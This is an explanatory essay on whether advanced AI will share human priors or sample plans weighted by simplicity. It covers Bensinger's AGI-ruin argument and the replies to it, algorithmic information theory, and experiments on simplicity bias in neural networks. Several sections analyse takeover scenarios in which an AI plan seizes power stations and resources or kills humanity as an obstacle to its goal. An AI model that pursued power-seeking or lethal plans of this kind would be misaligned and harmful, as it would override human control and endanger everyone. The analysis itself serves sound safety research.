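# Whether future AI systems will inherit human-like inductive biases or sample plans from a simplicity-weighted space

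## Two predictions about how advanced AI will think

People who forecast the behaviour of very capable AI systems disagree about how far those systems will think like humans. The debate centres on large language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous body of human writing and which companies then train to hold conversations, write software and carry out tasks. Researchers who hold the human-prior view expect such a system to pick up human habits of thought from the text, so that its plans would resemble those of a very able group of people. Those who hold the sampled-plan view expect the human origin of the data to matter much less once a system can do things that no person can. They expect its plans to look more like random draws from the set of all plans that work, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn.

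Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) illustrates the difference with the task of inventing fast whole-brain emulation. A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation of a brain, detailed enough to think as the original does, and a fast one thinks more quickly than the biological version. Nobody knows how to build one, but suppose someone gives the task to an AI system that could.

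If the human-prior view is right, the AI's proposal will read like one from a superb research institute. It might start with better microscopes for imaging brain tissue, move on to emulating a worm and then a mouse, budget for computer chips, and include a chapter on whose brain to scan and who must consent. It would not mention keeping the world's population alive, because people who write research plans take that for granted.

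If the sampled-plan view is right, the proposal may share little with the institute's except that it works. Success at something this hard takes a great deal of knowledge and machinery. A plan is more likely to succeed if it first secures as much energy, hardware and raw material as possible and makes sure that nobody can interfere. People consume resources and can interfere, for instance by building a rival AI. So a plan drawn at random from the ones that work would probably kill everyone on the way to a functioning emulation, even without any hatred of people.

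### The vocabulary

In this dispute, a plan is any sequence of actions that pushes the world toward some state. Thoughts and text outputs count as actions, so a written answer or the reasoning before it can be part of a plan. The plan generator is whatever produces the plan, such as a committee, a brain, or a trained network.

Both proposals above fulfil the request, so which one a plan generator produces depends on its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possibilities before anyone applies the evidence or discards the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator with human habits is a thousand times likelier to think of the institute's programme than of the ruthless one, and that the ruthless one succeeds nine times in ten while the institute's succeeds one time in ten. Among the successes, the institute's programme is still ahead by about 111 to 1. With the same success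 rates but even starting odds, the ruthless plan leads by nine to one. A human prior is the distribution of plans and judgements that humans would produce, or a learned approximation of it. Weighting plans by their length gives a different prior, and the two views disagree about which of these is closer to what a capable AI will have.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. For example, most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 8 continue with 16, but the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4, 8, and then 14. In people, inductive bias comes from biology and culture, and in a neural network it comes from the architecture, the training procedure and, some argue, the data.

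Instrumental convergence is the thesis that gaining resources and removing threats helps with almost any ambitious goal. This is why a plan for neuroscience research might include taking over power stations.

The remaining terms describe how developers make a language model. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which can continue many kinds of text but isn't specialised for any particular task. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more frequent. Most of the support for the human-prior view comes from pretraining. Much of the doubt about it comes from post-training, because rewarding results need not favour human ways of getting them. Distillation means training one system on the outputs of another so that it reproduces them. Some writers use the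 word more loosely to include pretraining, since the network learns to reproduce what humans have written.

### Mind space and mind children

The disagreement is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring and would carry on its culture. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued nearly the reverse in an essay on the space of possible minds. He wrote that all human minds sit in one tiny region of that space, and that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

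Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, sided with Moravec. He replied to the petunia line that the width of mind space is irrelevant, because training on human text puts a system in the human part of it. His earlier *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasted two views of the brain. According to evolved modularity, a position popular in evolutionary psychology, the brain is a collection of specialised mechanisms that evolution built one by one. According to the universal learning hypothesis, which Cannell favoured, it is mostly a general learning system that acquires its abilities from experience. Much of the later argument depends on which view is right. A machine that learns from the record of human experience can pick up much of what makes thought human if most of that comes from experience. But if most of it comes from evolved mechanisms, the machine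 may learn to describe their results without having the mechanisms themselves.

Quintin Pope made a related case in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a long reply to an interview. He expected AI systems to occupy only a small part of mind space, as humans do, by analogy with real-world data, which typically occupy a small part of the high-dimensional space that could hold them. The analogy supports the claim that AI systems will occupy a small region, but not that they will share the region humans occupy. For that he needed two further premises, that machine learning uses processes much like the brain's and that it learns from much the same data. Critics attacked both premises within weeks.

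### The exchange of April 2023

Bensinger, then on the staff of MIRI, published his post on the forum LessWrong a month after the release of GPT-4. It gives ten reasons for expecting disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and points 2 to 4 contain the sampled-plan view. He first argues that the danger lies in action sequences that push the world into any sufficiently hard-to-reach state, though people tend to blame something murky about agents or self-awareness. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would deliver fast emulation. Pressing a button to carry out that plan, he writes, would kill everyone with very high probability. He allows that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

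In point 3, he applies the thought experiment to real systems. He thinks machine learning is on course to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns" (the mathematician John von Neumann represents the limit of human brilliance). He thinks this holds even for systems trained on human text, because a system can model people without being a person, just as people can model clouds without being clouds. He is unsure whether systems like GPT can ever scale to a task like emulation, but his claim is about what they would be like if they did. In point 4, he argues that these systems lack a lot of complicated machinery found in the human brain, and that raising an AI like a child would not supply it. Engineers would have to reproduce that machinery in detail or invent another kind that confines a system to a much narrower set of plans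 while leaving it powerful enough to be useful.

Bensinger qualifies this claim in a footnote to point 3, conceding that neither approximation is particularly good for machine-learning systems. His point is that people feel safe around plans either because the plans are weak or because human brains made them, and that AI systems lack the human psychological universals and will not stay weak. The question is therefore which of the two poor approximations is closer "in the ways that matter". That qualification is important because a plan for emulation that rests on mathematics no person can follow is alien but may be harmless, and a plan for conquest can be human in every detail. The similarities that matter are the features of human plans that leave other people alive and in charge of their affairs.

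Pope replied on Twitter to a draft of the post, and Bensinger copied the reply into the comments. Pope argued that Bensinger had assumed a very pessimistic prior over plans and had hardly argued for it. He said that stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights step by step, is nothing like picking at random among all the networks that perform well. He also said that the field had converged on principles close to the brain's own, with most cognition coming from learning to predict and some reinforcement learning on top. Bensinger had observed that human plans don't look like random draws, and Pope counted this as evidence against the idea that searches which find other searches tend to produce random-looking plans. Evolution is the obvious example of such a search, since it discovered brains, which then discover plans.

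Several commenters thought Pope had misread the word "random". One pointed out that the imagined draw already favours short plans and that a bias toward simplicity is compatible with random sampling. In a later reply, Pope wrote that any plan generator can be described as random sampling from some prior, so the description has no consequences until someone specifies the prior and shows how it differs from the one behind human learning. His logic is right, and the sampled-plan view needs a stated prior before it predicts anything. Pope saw evidence both ways on whether brains and artificial networks converge in their inductive biases, with the balance slightly or moderately favouring convergence, and he called the implications for AI safety murky.

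A participant called dxu replied that knowing an inductive bias differs from humans' is enough to doubt that it will yield the kinds of plans people make, even if nobody can describe it exactly. Pope answered that inductive biases also differ among humans, without making them all terminally opposed to one another. He mentioned split-brain patients, whose brain architecture is quite unusual but who have not all developed values alien to other humans. He added that training on human data gives networks human-like inductive biases, at least somewhat. Another commenter agreed with dxu and proposed a version of the argument that doesn't mention randomness. It holds that human biology and culture give the distribution of human plans peculiar features that big neural networks will lack, so the networks' distribution will differ from any human's much more than two humans' distributions differ from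 each other. This version is easier to defend than the original, but it leaves open how large the difference is and whether it affects anything important. The commenter also granted that the large amount of human training data was a "ray of hope".

Cannell held the strongest form of the human-prior view. In the comments on Bensinger's post, he called language models "extremely human, not alien at all", arguing that they learn from basically the same data as brains, with similar objectives, and arrive at similar internal representations. One commenter suggested that even alien children brought to Earth and raised on television, the internet and video games would be closer to humans than a language model is. Cannell expected such children to turn out mostly as "earthlings in alien bodies", and didn't regard either them or the models as very alien. But he never claimed that human-like systems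 are safe by default. He pointed out that humans are not reliably on one another's side, and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* ends by granting that AI is dangerous because people are.

Two other contributions do not fit this division. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had also replied on Twitter, objected to the framing. He worried about agents that try to achieve goals, a worry Bensinger had listed as a misconception. Another commenter observed that someone with a good text predictor can ask it how a human would pursue a goal and follow the answer, instead of asking for a plan that achieves the goal. Someone who fears such systems therefore has to explain why predicted human plans would be dangerous, whereas Bensinger's argument is about a different and much larger set of plans.

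None of this was meant as a proof. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical argument with premises and a conclusion, Bensinger (2023) replied in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that people who expect disaster reached that view by weighing many lines of evidence probabilistically, not by a crisp deduction.

### Concepts, plans and motives

Much of the misunderstanding in that thread comes from conflating three questions. In the emulation project, these are whether a system knows what informed consent is, whether it includes a consent step in its plan, and whether it cares if the person whose brain will be examined has agreed. Each can be true without the next. A system that understands consent perfectly could use that knowledge only to predict which donors will complain. Another could include a consent form because research plans in its training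 data include one, then drop it as soon as doing so improves the plan's odds of success. A system that did care about agreement might obtain it in a way no human institute would consider, such as persuading the entire population to sign.

Most of Cannell's evidence bears on whether an AI system's concepts, the categories it uses internally to describe the world, are human-like. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* lists ways in which the language models of early 2023 resembled people, including a weakness for flattery and a susceptibility to priming (being swayed by something mentioned earlier). These are similarities in behaviour, however, and one commenter on Bensinger's post wanted evidence about the models' internal workings. The commenter gave the example of the Solomonoff inductor, an idealised predictor that considers every computer program consistent with its data and gives shorter programs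 more weight. It too would learn from human data by predicting what comes next, but nobody would conclude that it thinks as humans do. Cannell replied that with unlimited computing power the inductor would end up simulating actual human brains. The commenter answered that humans simulated somewhere inside a model need not be the ones who write the plans.

That answer is already about plans, specifically whether a system facing a hard task gives high probability to the courses of action that people would consider. Bensinger's thesis is about plans rather than concepts, so human-like concepts would not refute it. Cannell himself gave the clearest example. If many copies of AIXI, a theoretical agent that joins the Solomonoff inductor to a reward function, had different rewards, they would share one model of the world but make different plans, and might well kill each other. Conversely, a predictor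 with thoroughly foreign internals could print a perfectly human research programme if someone asked it what humans would do.

Motives are the outcomes a system favours for their own sake. Ngo's worry and Cannell's hope both concern motives. Cannell argued that sequences of human thought contain value judgements, so a model that learns to reproduce the sequences can absorb the values to some degree, and developers can steer the result by choosing the data. Bensinger's thought experiment deliberately leaves motives out. The plan is lethal even though the device that drew it has no motives and the person who presses the button may be kind. For a system that carries out its own plans over months, questions about its motives and its plans are harder to separate, because its motives will affect which plans it looks for and which it rejects.

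## Sampling plans weighted by simplicity

The phrase "weighted by length" in Bensinger's thought experiment has a standard mathematical reading. Choose a language in which every plan is a finite string of zeros and ones, and write ℓ(p) for the length of plan p in bits. Give p the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so that a plan of ten bits weighs 1/1,024 and every further bit halves the weight. Then apply the success condition. If s(p) is the probability that p achieves the goal, the probability of having drawn p, given that the drawn plan succeeded, is

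P(p | success) = 2^(−ℓ(p)) · s(p) / Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · s(q)

where the sum runs over all plans q in the language. The sum is the same for every plan, so the odds between two plans depend only on the difference in their lengths and the ratio of their chances of success.

### Making the weights add up

Weights can serve as probabilities only if they sum to at most one. If every string of bits counts as a plan, the sum is infinite. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^(−n), so the strings of each length add up to 1. The sum stays at most one if the language is prefix-free, meaning that no complete plan is the beginning of another. English isn't prefix-free, since "build a laboratory" is also the beginning of "build a laboratory on the Moon", but ending every plan with a special mark fixes this.

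Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses the example of the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights in a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1. The proof matches each codeword to the part of the line from 0 to 1 where the binary digits after the point begin with that codeword. The codeword 0 gets the lower half, 10 gets the next quarter, and any codeword of n bits gets an interval of length 2^(−n), which equals its weight. Two intervals overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free code never overlap and their total length cannot exceed 1.

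The weights are also coin-toss probabilities. If you toss a fair coin, write down heads and tails as bits, and stop when they form a complete plan, the chance of getting a particular plan is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* likewise defines the algorithmic probability of a string as the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) prints it when the input is random.

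If the plan language is a programming language, a plan can be a program that prints the actions, and a program that prints one step a thousand times is only slightly longer than one that prints it once. The length of the shortest program that prints a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat it as the formal measure of simplicity that Occam's razor needs, but point out that the choice of language remains somewhat subjective.

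### What survives a change of language

The invariance theorem limits that subjectivity. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s. Let K_U(x) be the complexity of a string x on a universal computer U, and K_V(x) its complexity on another computer V. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This is because U can run any program written for V if the program is preceded by an interpreter for V's language. The constant is the length of this interpreter, which is the same for every x. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives the example of an interpreter written in LISP, a programming language.

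This is a strong guarantee for prediction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a predictor that averages over many hypotheses and gives the best one an initial weight w. On a sequence of any length, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most −log₂ w bits. A language that makes the right hypothesis 1,000 bits longer than necessary therefore adds at most 1,000 bits to the total loss, which is negligible over a billion symbols.

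The theorem does not guarantee, however, that the shorter of two particular plans in one language is also the shorter in another. Suppose the interpreters between the languages are 1,000 bits long in each direction, which is 125 characters of ordinary text and much shorter than a real interpreter. The theorem then allows the difference in length between the plans to change by as much as 2,000 bits from one language to the other. Later data would not correct an error in the ranking, because the only evidence in Bensinger's thought experiment is that the plan succeeded.

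A small change to the language plans are written in can distort their weights. Müller describes a deliberately bad universal computer that emulates a natural one when a 1 is added to the front of the input. A language for plans can be changed in the same way, by adding a 1 to the front of every existing plan and giving the freed codeword, 0, to one favourite. Every other plan becomes only one bit longer, but the favourite now has at least half of the total weight. Such a language looks rigged, but Müller notes that the theory provides no obvious way to judge one universal computer a better choice than another.

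The guarantee also fails for systems that act. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI, the theoretical agent from Cannell's example. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it expected, but an agent that believes a door leads to ruin will never open it, so it never learns otherwise. Leike and Hutter constructed priors whose bias lasts indefinitely for this kind of reason, making AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can ease the problem, but a device that draws one plan and carries it out has no opportunity to explore.

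Leike (2016) concluded in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that allowing only natural languages, for example those with a short interpreter on some reference machine, just replaces the choice of language with the choice of reference machine.

### From hard goals to lethal plans

Given the model, Bensinger's argument has three stated premises and one unstated premise. The first is that anything that can achieve a goal as hard as fast emulation can usually do many other dangerous things. "Hard" has to mean hard to bring about in the physical world. Beating every Go professional is superhuman, but *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* notes that AlphaGo, which did so, considered only states of a Go board. With that restriction the premise is plausible, but it shows only that a successful plan will have dangerous means available, not that the plan will use them.

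The next premise gives a reason to use them, which is that a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and eliminates threats. This resembles instrumental convergence, but Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on that subject, distinguishes the two in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas Bensinger's premise is about most of the plans that achieve a single goal, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence.

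The distinction affects which evidence is relevant. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires have in common, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far theorems about power-seeking bear on existential risk. Both study tendencies across goals, and neither shows how much a takeover improves the odds of one research project. That depends on the planner's ability. Seizing the world's power stations provokes resistance, and a plan that fails at this stage never reaches the point of scanning a brain. The resistance may hardly matter to a planner far beyond human ability, but it could be the most likely cause of failure for one slightly better than a good institute.

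Bensinger's remaining premise is that people are both resources and threats. One commenter, who accepted much of the argument, expected such plans to involve taking over the world but not necessarily killing everyone, partly for reasons related to trade. This would make the conclusion less grim, though humans would still lose control.

Another commenter objected that people have carried out many plans and none has killed everyone. The builders of the atomic bomb checked beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. But humans made all those plans, so their record is poor evidence about plans sampled from a different distribution.

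None of the three premises is about length. For lethal plans to make up most of the weight, the added steps must increase a plan's weight more by raising its chance of success than they reduce it by making the plan longer. A commenter under the post pointed out that a fully worked-out plan for taking over the world might easily be more complex than a modest one, and asked why we should assume that takeover plans dominate.

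### What thirty extra bits cost

Suppose that in some language a modest plan takes 200 bits and has a 1% chance of success. A takeover plan takes 230 bits and has a 90% chance. (A real plan for emulation would be much longer, but only the difference matters.)

Before conditioning on success, the modest plan is 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) times more likely to be drawn than the takeover plan. The takeover plan is 90 times more likely to succeed, so among successful draws the modest plan is still about 12 million times more likely. A difference of 30 bits, which is less than four characters of plain text at eight bits each, therefore outweighs the difference between almost certain failure and almost certain success.

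On its own, the takeover plan outweighs the modest plan only if it is less than about 6.5 bits longer, because 2^6.5 is roughly 90. About 12 million takeover plans that are equally short and equally likely to work would together match the modest plan.

The commenter guessed that Bensinger had something like this in mind. A plan that takes control of everything has a large margin for error, so many small changes to it would still succeed. Twelve million variants would require only 24 yes-or-no details that don't affect the outcome, such as which of two power stations to seize first, since 24 such details yield almost 17 million. In a language that lets a plan leave such details open, the takeover plan could omit them and be about 24 bits shorter, with the same weight as all the variants combined. Having many variants and needing few extra bits are therefore the same advantage. The modest plan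 also has details that don't matter, such as which microscope to buy first, and each of these offsets the advantage from one of the takeover plan's.

The percentages, including the 1%, can also describe the share of each plan's close variants that would work, rather than uncertainty about a single plan. In a fixed world, every fully specified plan either works or doesn't, and looking safe in advance gives a working plan no advantage. The arithmetic is the same.

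Bensinger's best defence is that modest plans have almost no chance of achieving a very hard goal. If the modest plan is 30 bits shorter and the takeover plan has a 90% chance of success, the two are equally likely to be sampled when the modest plan's chance of success is about one in 1.2 billion. His argument therefore depends heavily on the goal being "superhumanly ambitious". If no modest plan has a realistic chance of producing fast emulation, the success condition rules out modest plans despite their being shorter. For an ambitious but more ordinary goal, which a good laboratory might reach with some luck, the laboratory's plan is more likely under the same model. Nobody has measured the difference in length or the chances of success for any goal of this kind, so the argument gives a condition under which lethal plans would dominate but doesn't show that the condition holds.

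### Conditioning, maximising and settling

So far, the success condition has filtered plans drawn by length, keeping only those that succeed. A system might choose in other ways, which lead to different plans in the example.

| How the system chooses | Plan it picks | What decides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Draws by length and keeps what succeeds | Modest, by about 12 million to 1 | Difference in length against ratio of success |
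| Takes the plan with the highest chance of success | Takeover | Chance of success alone |
| Goes through plans from the shortest and stops at the first with at least a 0.5% chance | Modest | Order of search and threshold |
| Does the same but insists on at least a 50% chance | Takeover | Order of search and threshold |

Much of the intuitive appeal of the lethal-plans argument comes from the second row. Turner writes it as a function that returns the plan p with the largest SuccessProbability(p), and thinks that people who locate the danger "in the task itself" are implicitly assuming it. This function ignores a plan's length, so if acquiring resources and control adds even slightly to the chance of success, it will choose a plan that acquires them.

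Turner compares this function with one that considers only safe plans. The safe chooser succeeds less often, and he calls the loss the alignment tax. In the example the tax is 89 percentage points, so refusing the takeover plan means nearly always failing. If a safe plan that works 85% of the time is added, the tax drops to 5 points. Most people would gladly accept that loss, but the pure maximiser still picks the takeover plan. In Turner's account, whether safe plans are scarce or less effective depends on the world, but whether a system accepts the lower success rate depends on how it chooses. He says the danger would lie in the task alone only if there were no safe way to succeed, as with torturing everyone forever.

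A system that settles for the first adequate plan is the least predictable of the three. The commenter who raised the problem of length pointed out that its choice is an empirical matter that depends on which plans it generates early. If a system with a 50% threshold generates the safe 85% plan before the takeover plan, it chooses the safe plan and stops searching.

Bensinger's text mixes filtering and maximising. His thought experiment describes a filtered draw, but he explains the lethal result by saying that gathering resources makes success more likely. That consideration is decisive for a maximiser but only one factor in a filtered draw. Turner allows that a weaker conjecture might hold, namely that optimising hard for success produces systems that select dangerous plans because unsafe plans are so dense. This conjecture is about the results of training, so it needs evidence about training.

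### Whose concepts make a plan short

The figures of 200 and 230 bits depend on the language used to describe the plans, which was not specified. Another language could give different figures even with the same concepts. For example, if every bit of every plan is written twice, the code is still prefix-free, but the plans take 400 and 460 bits. The longer encoding alone increases the modest plan's lead from 12 million to about 13 quadrillion.

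Changing the language in which plans are written can reverse the result. If the basic terms are particles and energy, a plan for emulation that keeps everyone alive has to define what a person is and what counts as harm, while an equally powerful careless plan does not. Suppose these definitions add only ten bits, which is a very low estimate, and care lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80%. The careless plan is then about 1,150 times as likely to be sampled.

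In a language made from the concepts of a human research institute, "develop brain emulation" already means doing it in the usual way, with living staff and consenting volunteers. The description of a plan that disregards everyone's survival has to include that disregard explicitly. If this adds ten bits, the odds favor the careful plan by about 910 to 1. The plans and their chances of success are the same as in the first language, but the default has changed from indifference to people to normal human practice.

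Information theory generalises this point. Bédard gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The ideal codeword for an outcome of probability P is −log₂ P bits long, so the code with the shortest average length for reporting the winners uses one bit for the favourite and six for each of the last four horses. The odds determine the codeword lengths and can be worked out from them.

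The same recipe works for the human prior. Each plan gets a codeword whose length is −log₂ of the probability that humans would produce it, rounded up to a whole number. By Kraft's theorem, a prefix-free code with these lengths exists. Sampling by simplicity in this code reproduces the human prior to within a factor of two for every plan, so the human-prior view is a case of simplicity-weighted sampling. "Simplicity-weighted" has no definite content, and can't conflict with anything, until someone specifies the language used to measure simplicity.

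The problem persists if plans can delegate. One commenter thought the shortest successful plans would look like "run this sketchy program on your cluster, then do what it says", with the program being an extremely capable and hostile AI. The commenter agreed that a plan drawn this way would probably end in a takeover, but found the argument almost circular because the danger came from an AI hidden inside the plan, and doubted that such strange spaces are a good guide to real AI. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of why random short plans kill people. But "fund the best neuroscience institute and do what it recommends" is also a very short plan if the language has names for institutions. If the language has to define an institute from scratch, the plan takes very many bits.

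Pope complained that talk of random sampling is empty until someone states the prior. Bensinger had written "in any extant formal language", and Pope asked whether he literally meant a formal language that exists today. If so, Pope asked, why should that language describe stochastic gradient descent well, and why should it describe it better than it describes human learning?

The best reply came later, from a commenter on Turner's post. The commenter conceded that the choice of distribution matters in principle, but argued that a claim about most programs can still be the right first explanation. Take a random Python program of length 10^6, on condition that running it leads to a working device for uploading minds. Perhaps almost every such program kills everyone, and perhaps this is the basic reason why a real AI that built the device would do so too. (Fixing the length gives much the same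 weights as before. A program with a short working core can fill the rest with anything behind a comment sign, so shorter cores occur in more programs.)

The commenter's analogy was a sliding door between two containers of gas. Someone who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. Even with only 10,000 particles, 55% is ten standard deviations from an even split. Someone could in principle track the particles and open and shut the door to let them through in only one direction, but nobody thinks this undermines the explanation.

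The reply shows that Pope's objection doesn't defeat the argument, because a result that holds under every distribution except a few contrived ones doesn't depend on naming the right one. The even split of a gas is such a result, since almost any ordinary way of filling and stirring the containers produces it. It is much less clear that plans behave this way. The careful and careless plans switched order when the vocabulary changed, and a research institute's vocabulary is much less contrived than a door that sorts particles. The commenter took no position on whether plans behave like gas, and said the discussion had provided no good arguments either way.

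Read literally, Bensinger's wording does name a family of languages. Python, LISP and the notations of formal logic have short expressions for loops and logical operations but none for a person's welfare, so a plan that looks after people is long in all of them. His claim about draws from those languages could well be true for goals so hard that modest plans have practically no chance of achieving them. The case for extending it to machine learning is weaker, because a neural network doesn't choose among strings of Python by length. Another commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* distinguished a preference for short plans from a preference for simple models of the world and of action, which then generate the plans. Either kind of simplicity can occur without the other. A few lines of code that search through every possible move can print a plan millions of steps long, and a network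 with billions of weights may need all of them to produce a plan as short as asking for consent.

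## What neural network training favours

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit acts on the next, rather than choosing among plans. A large language model has billions of weights. Together, the weights determine a function, which gives a definite output for every possible input. In a language model, the input is a piece of text and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The model produces a plan only when someone types a request and runs the function repeatedly, adding a word or fragment each time until the text is complete.

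Bensinger's thought experiment applies a simplicity weighting to the plans at the end of this chain. Experiments on neural networks have found a simplicity weighting near the beginning, in the step from weights to functions. This preference for simple functions differs from a preference for short plans, though the two are easy to confuse.

If a model always outputs the most likely next token, running the function it has learned on the request reproduces the plan. The plan's Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't be much greater than that of the function and the request combined. But this limit is very loose. If the shortest description of the network takes ten billion bits, the limit allows any plan that would fit into about 2,000 books.

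A function that produces longer plans can be simpler than one that produces shorter plans. Suppose one function adds a consent step to every plan that involves human subjects, and another leaves the step out whenever that would improve the odds of success. The first produces longer plans, but the second needs a way to determine when consent is a hindrance. If the network has no other use for that ability, the second function is probably more complex. But if the network already estimates the odds of success for everything else, the exception adds almost no complexity, and "do whatever works best" may be the simpler rule.

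### Random weights and simple functions

The basic experiment needs no training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis filled a small network with random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. The parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of the weights. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 binary answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions.

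Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if every function were equally likely. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function should turn up about once in 89 draws. If the law holds down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated because ten billion draws can show only the top of it.

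The common functions were simple. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Lempel-Ziv measure, related to file compression, which gives a low score to a list of answers that repeats itself. Every function with a high probability had a low score. The results fit an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Under this bound, only simple functions can be common. The theory predicts what form a bias would take but not whether networks have one, so the bias itself is an experimental finding. A four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, was also tested on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, and the more probable labellings were again the simpler ones.

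### Training compared with random sampling

Random weights practically never fit a real dataset, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). We can test how much SGD adds to the inductive bias by comparing it with a much slower method that draws random weights until a network gets every training example right. If both methods find the same functions with about the same frequencies, the bias was there before training began, and SGD is mainly a faster way to find those functions.

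*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a theoretical reason to expect SGD to behave somewhat like Bayesian sampling. SGD estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. If this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would follow the equation physicists use for a particle jostled by heat. With the right amount of noise, it would then end up in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the Bayesian evidence for that region, which is greater for wide regions than for narrow ones of the same depth.

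Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the resemblance in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They did this a million times from different random starting weights, stopping each time when the network made no mistakes on the training images, and recorded its answers on 100 other images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same 100 answers. That leaves 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions, all of which fit the training data.

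The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. The two methods shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the random ones. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

Random sampling would have taken far too long, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it with Gaussian processes, which describe how infinitely wide networks behave. The agreement also held, sometimes less tightly, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a network that classified film reviews. But an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD results. Optimiser, batch size and learning rate also made small but measurable differences. The team concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of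 the bias and that SGD is responsible for second-order effects.

### How strong the bias has to be

A bias toward simplicity could accompany good generalisation without causing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, investigated this with a network whose bias they could weaken. In networks of tanh units, widening the spread of the random starting weights makes complex functions more common. They returned to the seven-input problem, training a network with ten layers of 40 units on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and testing it on the other 64.

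About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The network with the normal spread of weights did well on simple target functions, while the one with eight times the spread did significantly worse on them. Both did badly on very complex ones.

The weakened network was still heavily biased, with the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. That was not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

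2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to give a simple function or a complex one. The normal network came close to this. When α is 0.9, random weights are about 1,000 times as likely to give a function with a complexity of 110 bits as one with a complexity of 10 bits, and the learner overfits.

The training data then reweight this nearly flat starting distribution. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the starting probabilities by this factor and predicted fairly accurately the complexity of the functions that SGD learned, for several targets and training set sizes. They saw the same general pattern with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where the full calculation was infeasible.

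Pope had demanded that proponents of the sampled-plan view specify their prior. This research provides one, though over functions rather than plans. The cancellation leaves a flat distribution over complexity, which doesn't pull a network toward the simplest conceivable rule, so the data largely determine how complex the learned function becomes. If the same holds for language models, which learn from text full of human habits and exceptions, the bias toward simplicity alone is no reason to expect those habits to disappear.

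None of these networks was a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, and all of them classified inputs instead of writing text. The 2025 paper cites work by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) on simplicity bias in transformers, but that study was about sparse Boolean functions, which depend on only a few of their inputs. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias. If so, SGD may match random sampling less closely in the systems that the debate is about.

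### The paper Pope cited

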